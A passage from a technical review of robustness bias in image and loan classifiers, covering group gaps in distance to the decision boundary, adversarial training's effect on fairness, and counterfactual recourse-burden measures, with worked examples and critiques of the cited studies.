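The second, randomised smoothing, gives a lower bound. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. It then uses that label's share of the copies to calculate a radius within which the label almost certainly stays the same. A larger share gives a larger radius. The method needs only the network's decisions, but the radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network under test.

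The researchers compared their estimates with the exact distance to the decision boundary in logistic regression for 151 groups from five image collections. They checked whether both gave σ the same sign, which shows whether a group is more or less robust than the rest.

| Estimate | What it gives | Access needed | Same sign as exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Upper bound | Gradients | 125 of 151 |
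| Carlini–Wagner | Upper bound | Gradients | 125 of 151 |
| Randomised smoothing | Lower bound for a smoothed model | Decisions | 101 of 151 |

Guessing would get about 75 of the 151 right. The attacks do clearly better, but 26 disagreements are more than one would expect from DeepFool, which treats boundaries as flat and was used here on a model whose boundaries are flat. The result also provides little evidence about demographic groups, because at least 130 of the 151 were object categories from the CIFAR collections of small photographs.

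On five deep networks, where the exact distance is unknown, the two attacks agreed on the sign in 708 of 755 cases. But both follow gradients, so they could overestimate distances in the same places. Smoothing agreed with them about 80% of the time on Adience, a collection of faces, and about 74% of the time on UTKFace. On the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 it agreed 54% of the time, little better than chance. Nanda and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison with smoothing, since smoothing changes the model before measuring it.

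### Race and age in UTKFace

UTKFace contains about 24,000 photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The networks sorted each face into one of five age groups. Predictions for Black faces tended to be less robust in every network, and those for Asian faces more robust, whether the estimate came from the attacks or from smoothing. Exact distances to the decision boundary in logistic regression also showed the bias against Black faces, but none against women. On Adience, robustness differed only slightly between women and men.

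Robustness also varied with age. In every network, faces aged 0–15 were more robust and those aged 40–60 less robust, while results for the 15–25 and over-60 groups differed between networks. Age could therefore confound the comparison between races. If one race's photographs include more children, that race will look more robust even if the network treats every race alike at a given age. Comparing races within a single age group would separate the effect of race from that of age.

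Some of the bias seems to predate any training on faces. Five of the networks had been pretrained to label ImageNet photographs, and they already showed gaps between groups after one pass through UTKFace. A network trained from scratch showed almost no gaps at that stage, but it was still close to guessing. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists pre-training among the causes of robustness bias, along with differences in feature distributions and class difficulty. Nanda and colleagues reduced the gaps by penalizing them during training, but they leave the choice of remedy to people who know the application.

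### Why random noise is a different test

A stability test with random noise doesn't require gradients, but it measures how often noise changes the label, rather than the smallest change that would do so. Suppose an image has 10,000 input values and lies at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary. A change only slightly longer than 1 is enough to cross the boundary if it points straight at it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every value has a typical length of 0.5 × √10,000 = 50, or fifty times the distance to the boundary, yet it changes the label only about 2.3% of the time.

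This is because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. Only the part pointing towards the boundary can move an input across it, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.5 regardless of the number of input values. It must exceed 1, or two standard deviations, for the input to cross.

Testing with noise can also miss a difference between groups. The same noise would change the label about three times in 100,000 at a distance of 2, and practically never at a distance of 4. A tester who tried 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph at each distance would probably see no label changes, even though an attacker could change the label of the closer photograph with an alteration half as large.

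Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by converting the share of unchanged labels into a distance. If the noise has standard deviation *s* and the most common label gets a share *p* of the copies, the radius is *s*Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the example, 97.7% of copies keep their label, which corresponds to two standard deviations, so the radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the true distance. The match is not exact when the boundary is curved. A thin sliver of another class can leave the smoothed classifier's label unchanged, even though an attacker would find it immediately.

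Noise is still worth testing because cameras produce it and most people who upload photographs are not attempting an attack. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, tested commercial face detectors on images with simulated natural corruptions. The detectors made more errors on older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting and dimly lit people. *FairSAM* (2025) notes that most research on fairness and robustness focuses on adversarial changes and little of it covers natural corruption.

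### Drawn-on stubble

A third option, which needs no gradients, is to apply the same realistic edit to every face. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) digitally added beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick to photographs of children. They then asked seven models whether each child was at least 13, the minimum age on many online platforms. Their flip rate counts only children whom the model had correctly judged too young before the edit, for the same reason that Nanda and colleagues leave out wrong predictions.

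Stubble worked best. It flipped 20.8% of correct decisions on average, and 61% for the weakest model, MiVOLO, on UTKFace. Flip rates also differed by race in FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age:

| Group | Flip rate with drawn stubble |
|---|---|
| Indian | 24.0% |
| Black | 23.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.2% |
| Latino | 17.9% |
| White | 17.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% |
| East Asian | 13.9% |

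The pattern resembles the earlier one, with Black faces easier to flip and East Asian faces harder. Girls flipped more often than boys under all four edits, by 10.2% to 7.8% for lipstick but only 19.2% to 17.9% for stubble. These figures are averages over the seven models, and MiVOLO alone accounts for almost half of the stubble total on FairFace, while LLaVA-1.6 flipped only 1.4% of the time. As in the loan model, flip rates also depend on which faces are already near the threshold. If the models already guessed high for Indian children, the same stubble would flip more of them.

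Studies of other models have also found gaps between groups. AI4Europe's *Subgroup-Robustness* describes a study of variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, where adversarial changes led to more misclassification of older women. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) studied changes to the training data instead of the input. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, they could prove predictions stable more often for some demographic groups than for others.

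### Does adversarial training widen the gaps?

The usual way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, but early results suggested that it helps some classes much more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that gaps between CIFAR-10 classes were negligible under ordinary training but large under adversarial training. Adversarial training raised errors on unaltered pictures of cats and dogs far more than on cars and ships, and it protected cats and dogs less from attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes in every set-up it tried, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same side effect and reduces it by modifying the labels during training.

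*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares 22 existing networks built to resist attack. It scores each image by subtracting the network's confidence in the strongest rival class from its confidence in the true class, then scaling the result to give a lower bound on the image's distance from the decision boundary. Wrong predictions score zero, and calculating the score requires only the network's outputs. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and the more robust networks tended to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes. Shah and colleagues conclude that improving robustness may make fairness worse.

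Their figures support the opposite conclusion if inequality is measured in relative terms. The network with the widest gap, 0.435, averages 0.488, while the one with the narrowest gap, 0.111, averages only 0.105, so its gap is larger than its average. The Gini index, another relative measure, is below 0.15 for every CIFAR-10 network that averages above 0.45, and above 0.19 for every one that averages below 0.25. The weakest class also scores higher in the more robust network, at 0.218 against 0.047. Since all 22 networks were built for robustness, the comparison can't show how adversarial training affects an ordinary network.

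Evidence about people is scarcer. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on the Adult income data without giving them each person's sex, then compared how often they predicted a high income for men and for women. On unaltered data, adversarial training barely changed the gap between the sexes, which went from 18.95 to 18.48 percentage points in logistic regression and from 18.64 to 18.30 in a small neural network. An attack widened the gap by 4.91 points in the ordinary logistic regression and 5.58 in the ordinary network, but by only 0.70 and 0.58 in the adversarially trained versions.

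The equal opportunity gap, which covers only people whose actual income was high, rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points in logistic regression and from 8.0 to 8.7 in the neural network. Those increases are uncertain because each model was run three times and the results varied by more than four points between runs. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work in which adversarial training made a related measure worse on the same data. Adversarial training can therefore leave one fairness measure unchanged while possibly worsening another. Neither measure shows how far men and women lie from the boundary.

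*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a theory that could explain mixed results. Its model has one feature that always indicates the right answer and another that usually does. For example, a watery background usually indicates a water bird. The under-represented subgroups are the exceptions, such as water birds photographed on land. If the background is easier to learn than the bird and almost always matches it, training on attacked data can make the classifier rely on the background even more, which hurts performance on the exceptions. If the match is only moderate, or the bird is easier to learn, attacks that shift every feature by the same small amount can have the opposite effect. The analysis covers linear classifiers, and the experiments use synthetic data.

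Correcting unfairness can reduce robustness. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) analyse a classifier that separates two equally large groups on a single scale, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. If the first group has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 5, the most accurate threshold is about 0.79, which misclassifies 4% of the first group and 48% of the second. Equalising the error rates moves the threshold to −0.67, where both are 37%. The threshold is then near the centre of the tightly packed first group, whose average distance from the boundary falls from 1.82 to 0.84. The second group's average rises only from 3.99 to 4.21, so the overall average drops from 2.91 to 2.53. Tran and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the threshold that equalises the errors gives the smallest average distance of any threshold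 between the two centres.

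## Loan and income models: the cost of reversing a rejection as a fairness measure

Suppose a bank rejects 50 of 100 applicants from group A, at an average distance of 2 from approval, and 20 of 100 from group B, at an average distance of 3. If burden is averaged over rejected applicants only, it is 2 for group A and 3 for group B. If it is averaged over the whole group, with accepted applicants counted as zero, it is 50 × 2/100 = 1.0 for group A and 20 × 3/100 = 0.6 for group B, so group A now has the higher burden. CERTIFAI's formula can be read either way, and later researchers have used both versions.

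### Rejected applicants or the whole group

Sharma and Paydarfar (2020), in *FaiR-N*, count accepted people as zero. They note that if every rejected person counted as 1, whatever their distance, comparing burdens would amount to testing demographic parity. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, write the whole-group version as a product:

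$$C_s=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta \mid S=s,\ \hat Y=0\,]\times P(\hat Y=0\mid S=s)$$

The first factor is the average recourse cost δ of rejected people in group *s*, and the second is the group's rejection rate. A demographic parity audit measures only the rejection rate, while the rejected-only version of burden measures only the average recourse cost.

van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues (2022), in *Bursting the Burden Bubble*, compared the rejected-only version with demographic parity, using CERTIFAI's search and logistic regression. They built two synthetic datasets of 80 people each, then took a sample of 1,000 from a Taiwanese dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, where the favourable decision is a prediction that the customer will not default. The last column below multiplies their burdens by the rejection rates.

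| Data and group | Acceptance rate | Burden, rejected only | Burden, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1, group 0 | 0.500 | 11.6 | 5.80 |
| Synthetic 1, group 1 | 0.500 | 4.65 | 2.33 |
| Synthetic 2, group 0 | 0.571 | 3.31 | 1.42 |
| Synthetic 2, group 1 | 0.667 | 11.0 | 3.67 |
| Taiwan, women | 0.967 | 1.38 | 0.046 |
| Taiwan, men | 0.948 | 0.940 | 0.049 |

In the first synthetic dataset, an outcome audit would find no disparity, although rejected members of group 0 are much farther from approval than those of group 1. In the second, group 0 has the lower acceptance rate but group 1 has the higher burden. Both results hold for either version of burden, so burden can reveal disparities that acceptance rates miss.

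The Taiwanese result is less clear. Rejected women had a burden 1.47 times that of rejected men, but the model rejected women less often. When the burden is averaged over all women and all men, the difference almost disappears, and the burden is slightly lower for women. At those rejection rates, the averages for rejected people cover at most about 52 people. Van Rosmalen and colleagues also warn that the difference could be a measurement error, because they could not see whether the search had found good counterfactuals in 19 dimensions. They could have checked by comparing the search results with the exact distances, which are available for logistic regression.

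### Counting only the people a model should have accepted

Neither version distinguishes an applicant who would have defaulted from one who would have repaid. Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, proposed the normalised accuracy weighted burden (NAWB), which counts only false negatives, the people a model rejects although their true outcome is the good one. Fragkathoulas and colleagues give the formula in their 2024 overview:

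$$\mathrm{NAWB}_s=\frac{\sum_{i\in FN_s} d(x_i,x'_i)}{L\,P_s}$$

Here *FN*ₛ is the set of false negatives in group *s*, *P*ₛ is the number of people in the group whose true outcome is good, and *L* is the number of features. The result equals the false negative rate times the average distance of the false negatives, divided by *L*.

In the earlier outcome audit, 80 people in each group would have repaid, and the bank approved 56 of them in group A and 40 in group B, so the false negative rates are 30% and 50%. If the wrongly rejected applicants are an average distance of 2 from their counterfactuals in group A and 1 in group B, and the model has two features, the NAWB is 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B. Group A has the higher NAWB despite its lower false negative rate because its wrongly rejected applicants need larger changes, on average, to be approved.

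Barrainkua and colleagues use a measure called social burden, which they trace to a 2019 paper by Milli and colleagues:

$$B_s=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta \mid S=s,\ Y=1,\ \hat Y=0\,]\times(1-\mathrm{TPR}_s)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a good true outcome whom the model accepts. Since 1 − TPR is the false negative rate, social burden is NAWB without the division by *L*, so the two rank groups identically for any one model and distance measure. Like equal opportunity, both require repayment outcomes, which a bank never sees for applicants it rejects.

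Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, but groups with equal rates can still have different social burdens. Suppose the bank approves 60 of the 80 good applicants in each group. If the other 20 are at an average distance from approval of 1 in group A and 4 in group B, the social burdens are 0.25 and 1.0. Applicants at the same distance may also face different costs. For example, two more years of stable employment is harder to achieve for someone in precarious work.

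A model can close the gap by making the better-off group worse off, so Barrainkua and colleagues also report the social burden of the worst-off group. They propose a training method, MISOB, to reduce that burden. MISOB calculates each person's contribution to the total social burden, then retrains the model with more weight on those who contribute most. With 1,000 people and the experiments' setting of 0.3, someone who accounts for 1% of the total gets a weight of 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 4. MISOB does not require data on anyone's group.

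They tested MISOB on a neural network trained on the Adult income data and compared it with a method from Hardt and colleagues that equalises true positive rates by randomly flipping some decisions after training. The table shows the social burden of the worst-off racial group, averaged over ten splits of the data, for three counterfactual search methods.

| Search method | Original model | True positive rates equalised | MISOB |
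|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 |
| Wachter's method | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| CCHVAE | 6.25 | 11.20 | 4.03 |

MISOB reduced the burden with every search method and kept accuracy at 81% to 82%. When the researchers equalised true positive rates between men and women instead of between races, the adjusted model accepted almost nobody. The true positive rate was zero for both sexes, so the rates were equal, but the worst-off group's burden, measured with Growing Spheres, rose from 4.73 to 24.46.

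That collapse is weak evidence about equal opportunity in general, but the same conflict appeared in milder form on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about financial distress. Equalising true positive rates between people aged 30 or under and older people cut the gap in those rates from 33 percentage points to 1, but the gap in social burden, measured with Growing Spheres, grew from 0.20 to 3.79. Random flipping may be partly responsible, since no change to an application reliably reverses a rejection made by chance. The neural network was also only 56% accurate on data where guessing gets 50%. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, MISOB cut the worst-off group's burden from 30.92 to 13.78, but the standard deviations across splits were 61 and 39, too large to support a conclusion.

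### Do recourse gaps and error-rate gaps shrink together?

Sharma and Paydarfar reached a more optimistic view of the relationship. They trained networks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}+\lambda_F\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}_a[d]-\mathbb{E}_b[d]\bigr|+\frac{\lambda_R}{\mathbb{E}[d]}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second penalises the gap in burden between groups *a* and *b*, counting accepted people as zero. The third rewards a large average distance over everyone, accepted or not, for robustness. It conflicts with the second whenever closing the gap requires moving the boundary towards rejected people.

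A gap between groups in the cost of reversing a rejection does not imply a gap in their error rates, or vice versa. A perfectly accurate model makes no errors for either men or women, yet the women it rejects may be farther from the decision boundary than the men. Conversely, men and women may be equally far from the boundary on average while their error rates differ.

They argue that closing the recourse gap during training should also narrow the gaps in error rates. If the decision boundary moves away from the advantaged group, which has easier recourse, the model rejects more of that group's borderline members, which lowers the group's true and false positive rates. If the boundary instead moves towards the disadvantaged group, the model accepts more of its borderline members, which raises that group's rates.

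This argument works only if the group with the lower burden also starts with the higher rates. In van Rosmalen's second synthetic dataset, however, group 1 has both the higher burden and the higher acceptance rate, and the model makes no errors on either group. Either change in the argument, rejecting more of group 0 or accepting more of group 1, would widen the gap in acceptance rates and create a gap in error rates.

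Sharma and Paydarfar tested the idea on Adult, German Credit and MEPS, a US survey of medical spending used here to predict who will need a lot of care. They report the recourse gap as an index, *e*^(−gap). The table shows these values converted back to gaps, and each cell compares an ordinary network with one trained with their method.

| Dataset | Recourse gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Accuracy |
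|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.69 → 0.03 | 39.9 → 5.0 points | 10.5 → 1.7 points | 82.1% → 80.8% |
| German Credit (age) | 0.06 → 0.06 | 12.0 → 5.3 points | 21.5 → 8.2 points | 76.7% → 75.0% |
| MEPS (race) | 0.32 → 0.05 | 10.4 → 3.5 points | 2.3 → 1.0 points | 84.8% → 83.8% |

On Adult and MEPS, the recourse gap and the error-rate gaps shrank together. On German Credit, the error-rate gaps more than halved while the recourse gap barely changed, so something other than a smaller recourse gap must have narrowed them.

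The distances in the table are differences between the network's raw scores for the two classes, which take little computation but can shrink without the boundary moving. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on Adult with CERTIFAI's search, and the difference in burden between men and women still fell, from 0.68 to 0.06. Four existing methods designed to narrow error-rate gaps also reduced it, to between 0.16 and 0.23. Those methods move the boundary because they change the training data or the training itself. The random flipping that Barrainkua and colleagues tested does not move the boundary, which may explain why their results were in the opposite direction.

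### FACEGroup: feasible routes and hidden subgroups

All these measures assume that a rejected person can reach the counterfactual. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) requires each counterfactual to be a real person in the data whom the model accepts and whom the rejected person could come to resemble through a series of small, possible changes. It builds a feasibility graph in which each person is a node. An arrow runs from one person to another if the change is possible (race cannot change and age cannot fall) and its cost is below a limit ε (0.4 on the Adult dataset). A counterfactual is feasible if a path of arrows leads to it from the rejected person.

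The graph falls apart into components with no arrows between them, and each component defines a subgroup that shares a set of possible counterfactuals. The method then looks for a small set *S* of accepted people that gives every rejected person in a group *X* a feasible target. Two numbers summarise the difficulty:

$$k_0=\min\{\,|S| : S \text{ covers } X\,\},\qquad d_0=\min\{\,\mathrm{cost}(X,S) : S \text{ covers } X\,\}$$

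The cost of a set of counterfactuals is the largest distance from any person to their nearest counterfactual, so *d*₀ is a worst case, whereas burden is an average. On the Adult dataset, with an XGBoost model (a large set of decision trees), women needed 9 counterfactuals and men needed 12. The worst-case distance was 0.93 for women and 1.04 for men. Fragkathoulas and colleagues interpret this as showing that men face greater difficulty, but the rejected men fall into five components and the women into three, and each component needs at least one counterfactual. The most counterfactuals needed in any single component was 7 for women and 4 for men.

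Group size also affects the worst case, because a larger group is more likely to include someone far from approval. The paper's coverage percentages are consistent with an audit of about 65 women and 438 men. When the researchers instead measured the area under the curve of coverage against cost, with 13 counterfactuals allowed, women and men scored almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.91.

In the main subgroup finding, Black women and Black men had the highest *k*₀ and *d*₀ within their sex. Comparing only men with women would hide this disparity. The labels are puzzling, however, because the paper identifies the three components of women as Black, American Indian and Asian or Pacific Islander, although about 85% of the people in Adult are white. Either white women dropped out of the audit or one of the labels is wrong.

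The audit also leaves out everyone with no feasible counterfactual. Reversing the decision is hardest for these people, so a group with many of them could look better off than it is. Reporting their share of each group alongside *k*₀ and *d*₀ would solve this.

### How much depends on the distance and the search

In a linear model, the choice of distance measure does not affect the ratio between two groups' burdens, provided that the features are numerical and all applicants can change them. An applicant's distance from the decision boundary is their shortfall in points divided by a constant that depends on the measure but is the same for every applicant.

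This no longer holds when the boundary bends. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 80 or at least 6 years in their job. Rejected applicants in group A typically have an income of 70 and 3 years in the job, and those in group B an income of 50 and 5 years. With a MAD of 20 for income and 1 for tenure, the nearest counterfactual for group A adds 10 to income, at a distance of 0.5. For group B it adds one year of tenure, at a distance of 1, so group B has twice the burden. If the MAD for tenure is 4 instead, group B's distance falls to 0.25 and its burden is half of group A's.

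Some researchers try to define cost more realistically. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, compare the minimal interventions that members of each group would need. An intervention can have side effects, as when another year in the job also brings a pay rise. FACTS, a framework described in the 2024 overview by Fragkathoulas and colleagues, can avoid averaging distances. One of its tests compares the share of each group that could win approval using a fixed set of actions.

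The search method affects the measured social burden even when the model and the distance measure stay the same. In the Adult experiment by Barrainkua and colleagues, the worst-off racial group in the original model had a social burden of 1.28, 4.56 or 6.25, depending on the search method. Wachter's method follows gradients towards the boundary. Growing Spheres samples random points at increasing distances until the model accepts one, and its much higher figure suggests that it often missed closer counterfactuals. CCHVAE searches regions where real people are common, so it accepts longer distances by design.

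The measured gap between groups varied with the search method. Among combinations of race and gender, the worst-off group's social burden exceeded the best-off group's by about 24% with Wachter's method, 54% with Growing Spheres and 92% with CCHVAE. These results suggest that the searches do not all inflate every distance by a uniform factor, since that would have left the percentage gap unchanged. An auditor could call the same model mildly or severely unequal, depending on the method.

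A closer counterfactual isn't always better, because it may be impossible to reach. Fragkathoulas and colleagues placed the counterfactuals from two other group methods, AReS and GLOBE-CE, in their feasibility graph for Adult. Only 15.7% of the AReS counterfactuals and 0.2% of the GLOBE-CE ones had a feasible connection to anyone. When step size was the only constraint, the figures were 52.3% and 84.6%. FACEGroup necessarily scored 100%, because it draws its counterfactuals from the same graph.

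### Similar applicants, different counterfactuals

Two people with almost the same finances can receive very different counterfactuals. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one rejected applicant needs a small rise in income to be approved, while a similar applicant needs a large rise and other changes. Artelt and colleagues regard this difference as unfair to the individual and measure it by adding noise to an input and recording how far its counterfactual moves.

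For a linear classifier with *d* features, adding noise with a variance of 1 to each feature provably moves the nearest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of *d* − 1. The counterfactuals of the original and noisy inputs both lie on the decision boundary, so the noise component perpendicular to the boundary has no effect on the distance between them. Only the *d* − 1 components parallel to the boundary matter, so the distance grows with the number of features.

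This instability affects where the counterfactual lies, but burden depends only on its distance. Suppose two rejected applicants are 0.1 apart and the first one's nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 1. That counterfactual is at most 1.1 from the second applicant, so their exact recourse costs can differ by at most 0.1. If an audit reports very different costs for the two, either the search missed a closer counterfactual or a constraint affects only one of them. For example, if age cannot decrease, a 29-year-old can reach a counterfactual with an age of 30, but a 31-year-old cannot.

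In the experiments with softmax regression, a linear model, noise moved the nearest counterfactuals roughly as far as it moved the inputs, which fits this reading. The counterfactuals moved by a median total of 10.2 on a dataset of wines, 24.0 on breast cancer records and 53.7 on handwritten digits. The noise itself typically adds up to about 10, 24 and 51 across the datasets' 13, 30 and 64 features. Requiring counterfactuals to resemble real members of the target class, as Artelt and colleagues recommend, cut the movement to 1.9 for the wines but only to 22.5 for the breast cancer records and 48.8 for the digits.

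Even a stable distance can understate the effort that recourse takes. The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, which leaves no margin for setbacks. If Dana raises her income by exactly 5 and then loses 1, the loan model rejects her again. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, prove that any setback in the features a person set out to change invalidates an optimal counterfactual, though more of the same effort can restore it. A shift in a feature the person did not plan to change, such as the inflation rate, can make approval permanently impossible.

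In their experiments on five datasets, including credit and income data, such setbacks often raised the effort of recourse far above the original distance. A change of 3 that risks a setback of 2.5 can take more total effort than a change of 4 that risks a setback of 1. Two groups with equal burdens may therefore need unequal effort in practice if one group's income is less steady.

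## When a more robust model makes rejections harder to reverse

CERScore and burden both average distances to the nearest counterfactual, so a change that makes a model look more robust can also make its rejections harder to reverse. This conflict does not arise for accepted applicants, because they benefit from a secure approval.

Suppose the bank raises the loan model's penalty on group B from 15 points to 25. Dana now falls 15 points short instead of 5, and Lee falls 35 short instead of 25. Two approved applicants from group A keep their scores of 120 and 130. The table gives each distance with group held fixed and a MAD of 20 for income and 1 for tenure.

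| | Penalty of 15 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (B, rejected) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lee (B, rejected) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| First applicant from A (approved) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second applicant from A (approved) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| CERScore | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Burden on group B | 0.75 | 1.25 |

No decision changes, so an outcome audit would give the same result as before, and the flip rate for Dana and Lee stays at one half. The result of a stability test improves, because an error of up to 6 in Dana's recorded income used to reverse the rejection one time in twelve and now never does. The bank's change makes the model more discriminatory but also 25% more robust as measured by CERScore.

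### Adversarial training and the cost of recourse

Adversarial training is designed to lengthen distances. It minimises the worst loss that any change within a radius ε of each training example can cause. In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how this affects rejected people. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, a set of criminal records used here to predict who should get bail. They used ordinary training and adversarial training at seven radii from 0.02 to 0.3, then ran four search methods on each model. They recorded the average straight-line distance to the counterfactuals and their validity, the share that actually received the favourable decision.

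For a linear model, the cost has a closed form. Let the score be *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, let *s* be the target score, and let *m* = *s* − *f*(*x*) be the shortfall. Wachter's method, with squared straight-line distance, looks for the change δ that minimises (*w*·δ − *m*)² + λ‖δ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta^*=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived this solution in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. As λ shrinks, the length of δ\* approaches |*m*|/‖*w*‖, the exact distance to the boundary. Krishna and colleagues print the linear formula with an extra λ in the numerator, which would make the change required for recourse approach zero as λ did. Their formula for neural networks doesn't have the extra λ.

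They then bound the difference in cost between an ordinary model (NR) and a robust one (R):

$$\bigl|\,\|\zeta_{NR}\|-\|\zeta_R\|\,\bigr|\le\lambda\,\frac{2\|w_{NR}\|+\Delta}{\|w_{NR}\|\,(\|w_{NR}\|-\Delta)}$$

Here ζ is the recommended change, and Δ is an upper bound on the distance between the two models' weights after training. Δ grows with the radius, the number of features and the number of training rounds.

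The bound limits the size of the difference but not its direction, so it is also consistent with a lower recourse cost under the robust model. It stays above zero even at a radius of zero, where the two models are identical. A difference in weights also need not mean a difference in cost. For example, halving every weight and the threshold halves the shortfall but leaves the boundary, and therefore the cost, unchanged.

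Another theorem gives a condition under which validity is at least as high for the ordinary model as for the robust one. But the proof starts from that conclusion and works towards the condition, so it does not show that the condition is sufficient. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes from the experiments.

In the experiments, recourse required larger changes to the input under the robust models than under the ordinary ones, and the difference grew with the radius on all three datasets. On Adult, making the networks deeper or wider did not remove this difference. Validity fell as the radius grew, and average validity reached zero at radii above 0.2.

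Some rejected people may have had a way to obtain approval despite that zero. Krishna and colleagues limited the resources of each search, so a search could have stopped before it reached a more distant counterfactual. They conclude that the search takes a lot of computation when models are robust. Some models may also have approved almost nobody. For a linear model, adversarial training acts as a penalty on large weights that grows with the radius, and a model whose weights shrink to zero gives everyone the same answer. Approval rates for each radius would help to separate these explanations. The experiments also don't report by group how much people would have to change, so they don't show whether adversarial training widens gaps in burden.

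### A separate radius for each person

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) trace the problem to the use of one radius for everyone. If training keeps every example at least ε from the boundary, no rejected applicant among them can reverse the decision with a change smaller than ε. The people who had nearly qualified therefore lose most. For example, if two rejected applicants are 0.03 and 0.40 from the boundary, training with a radius of 0.1 pushes the first out to at least 0.1, more than tripling the change that applicant needs, and need not affect the second.

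Adaptive training gives each example its own radius. After each round, the radius grows by a fixed step if an attack within it failed and shrinks if the attack succeeded, so an applicant who is naturally close to the boundary can stay close. A related method, max-margin training, increases the distance to the boundary only for examples that the model classifies correctly, up to a set maximum.

Hardy and colleagues compared the training methods on Adult, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, a set of 9,871 credit records used to predict whether people will repay a home equity loan. For each dataset they trained seven networks: one ordinary, one adaptive, one max-margin and four with fixed radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They then used three methods to search for counterfactuals for 1,000 rejected people.

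Adaptive training produced recourse that required smaller changes than fixed-radius training did, and max-margin training added almost nothing to the changes rejected people had to make. Both preserved more of the recourse that requires only very small changes, which Hardy and colleagues define as every feature changing by less than 0.05. They report these results only in charts. However, fixed-radius networks resisted attacks better within the radius used in training, though they deteriorated faster beyond it. The gains in robustness from max-margin training were steady but more moderate. Adaptive training also reduced accuracy on Adult and HELOC about as much as training with a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.1.

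The max-margin result is unintuitive, as Hardy and colleagues note. With an exact search, an attack with a budget of 0.1 succeeds on everyone within 0.1 of the boundary and no one else, so if fewer attacks succeed, some people must be farther from the boundary. These may mostly be accepted people, whom the recourse figures leave out. The two measures also differ, which may matter: the attacks limit the largest change to any single feature, while recourse is measured by straight-line distance. Or the gain in robustness may be small, since distances to the boundary under max-margin training closely matched those of the ordinary network. Separate attack success rates for accepted and rejected people would show whether the method avoids the trade-off or only reduces its size.

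### Is a nearest counterfactual an adversarial example?

Easy recourse is worth preserving only if it reflects a real improvement. Hardy and colleagues warn that a plan that wins approval without making the applicant more likely to repay puts both applicant and lender at financial risk. A short distance between rejection and approval could be an achievable route to a loan or a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a joint score cannot distinguish the two.

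In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and attribute the difference between them to semantics. Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when the algorithms return the same point. For a linear score, Wachter's method and the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks all move the input in the direction of the weight vector *w*. They differ only in how far they move it, and with suitable settings they stop at the same point. The paper gives a specific non-zero λ for an exact match, but its formula produces one only as λ approaches zero. The possible gap between the methods' results narrows as the input gets closer to the decision boundary.

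On Adult and COMPAS, Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared which features each algorithm changed most. The rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both algorithms followed gradients or both searched regions where real data are common, but as low as 0.63 when the two were of different kinds. These figures probably overstate the similarity in practice, because the experiment allowed every feature to change. A bank giving advice would have to rule out changes to age or race that someone falsifying a form could make.

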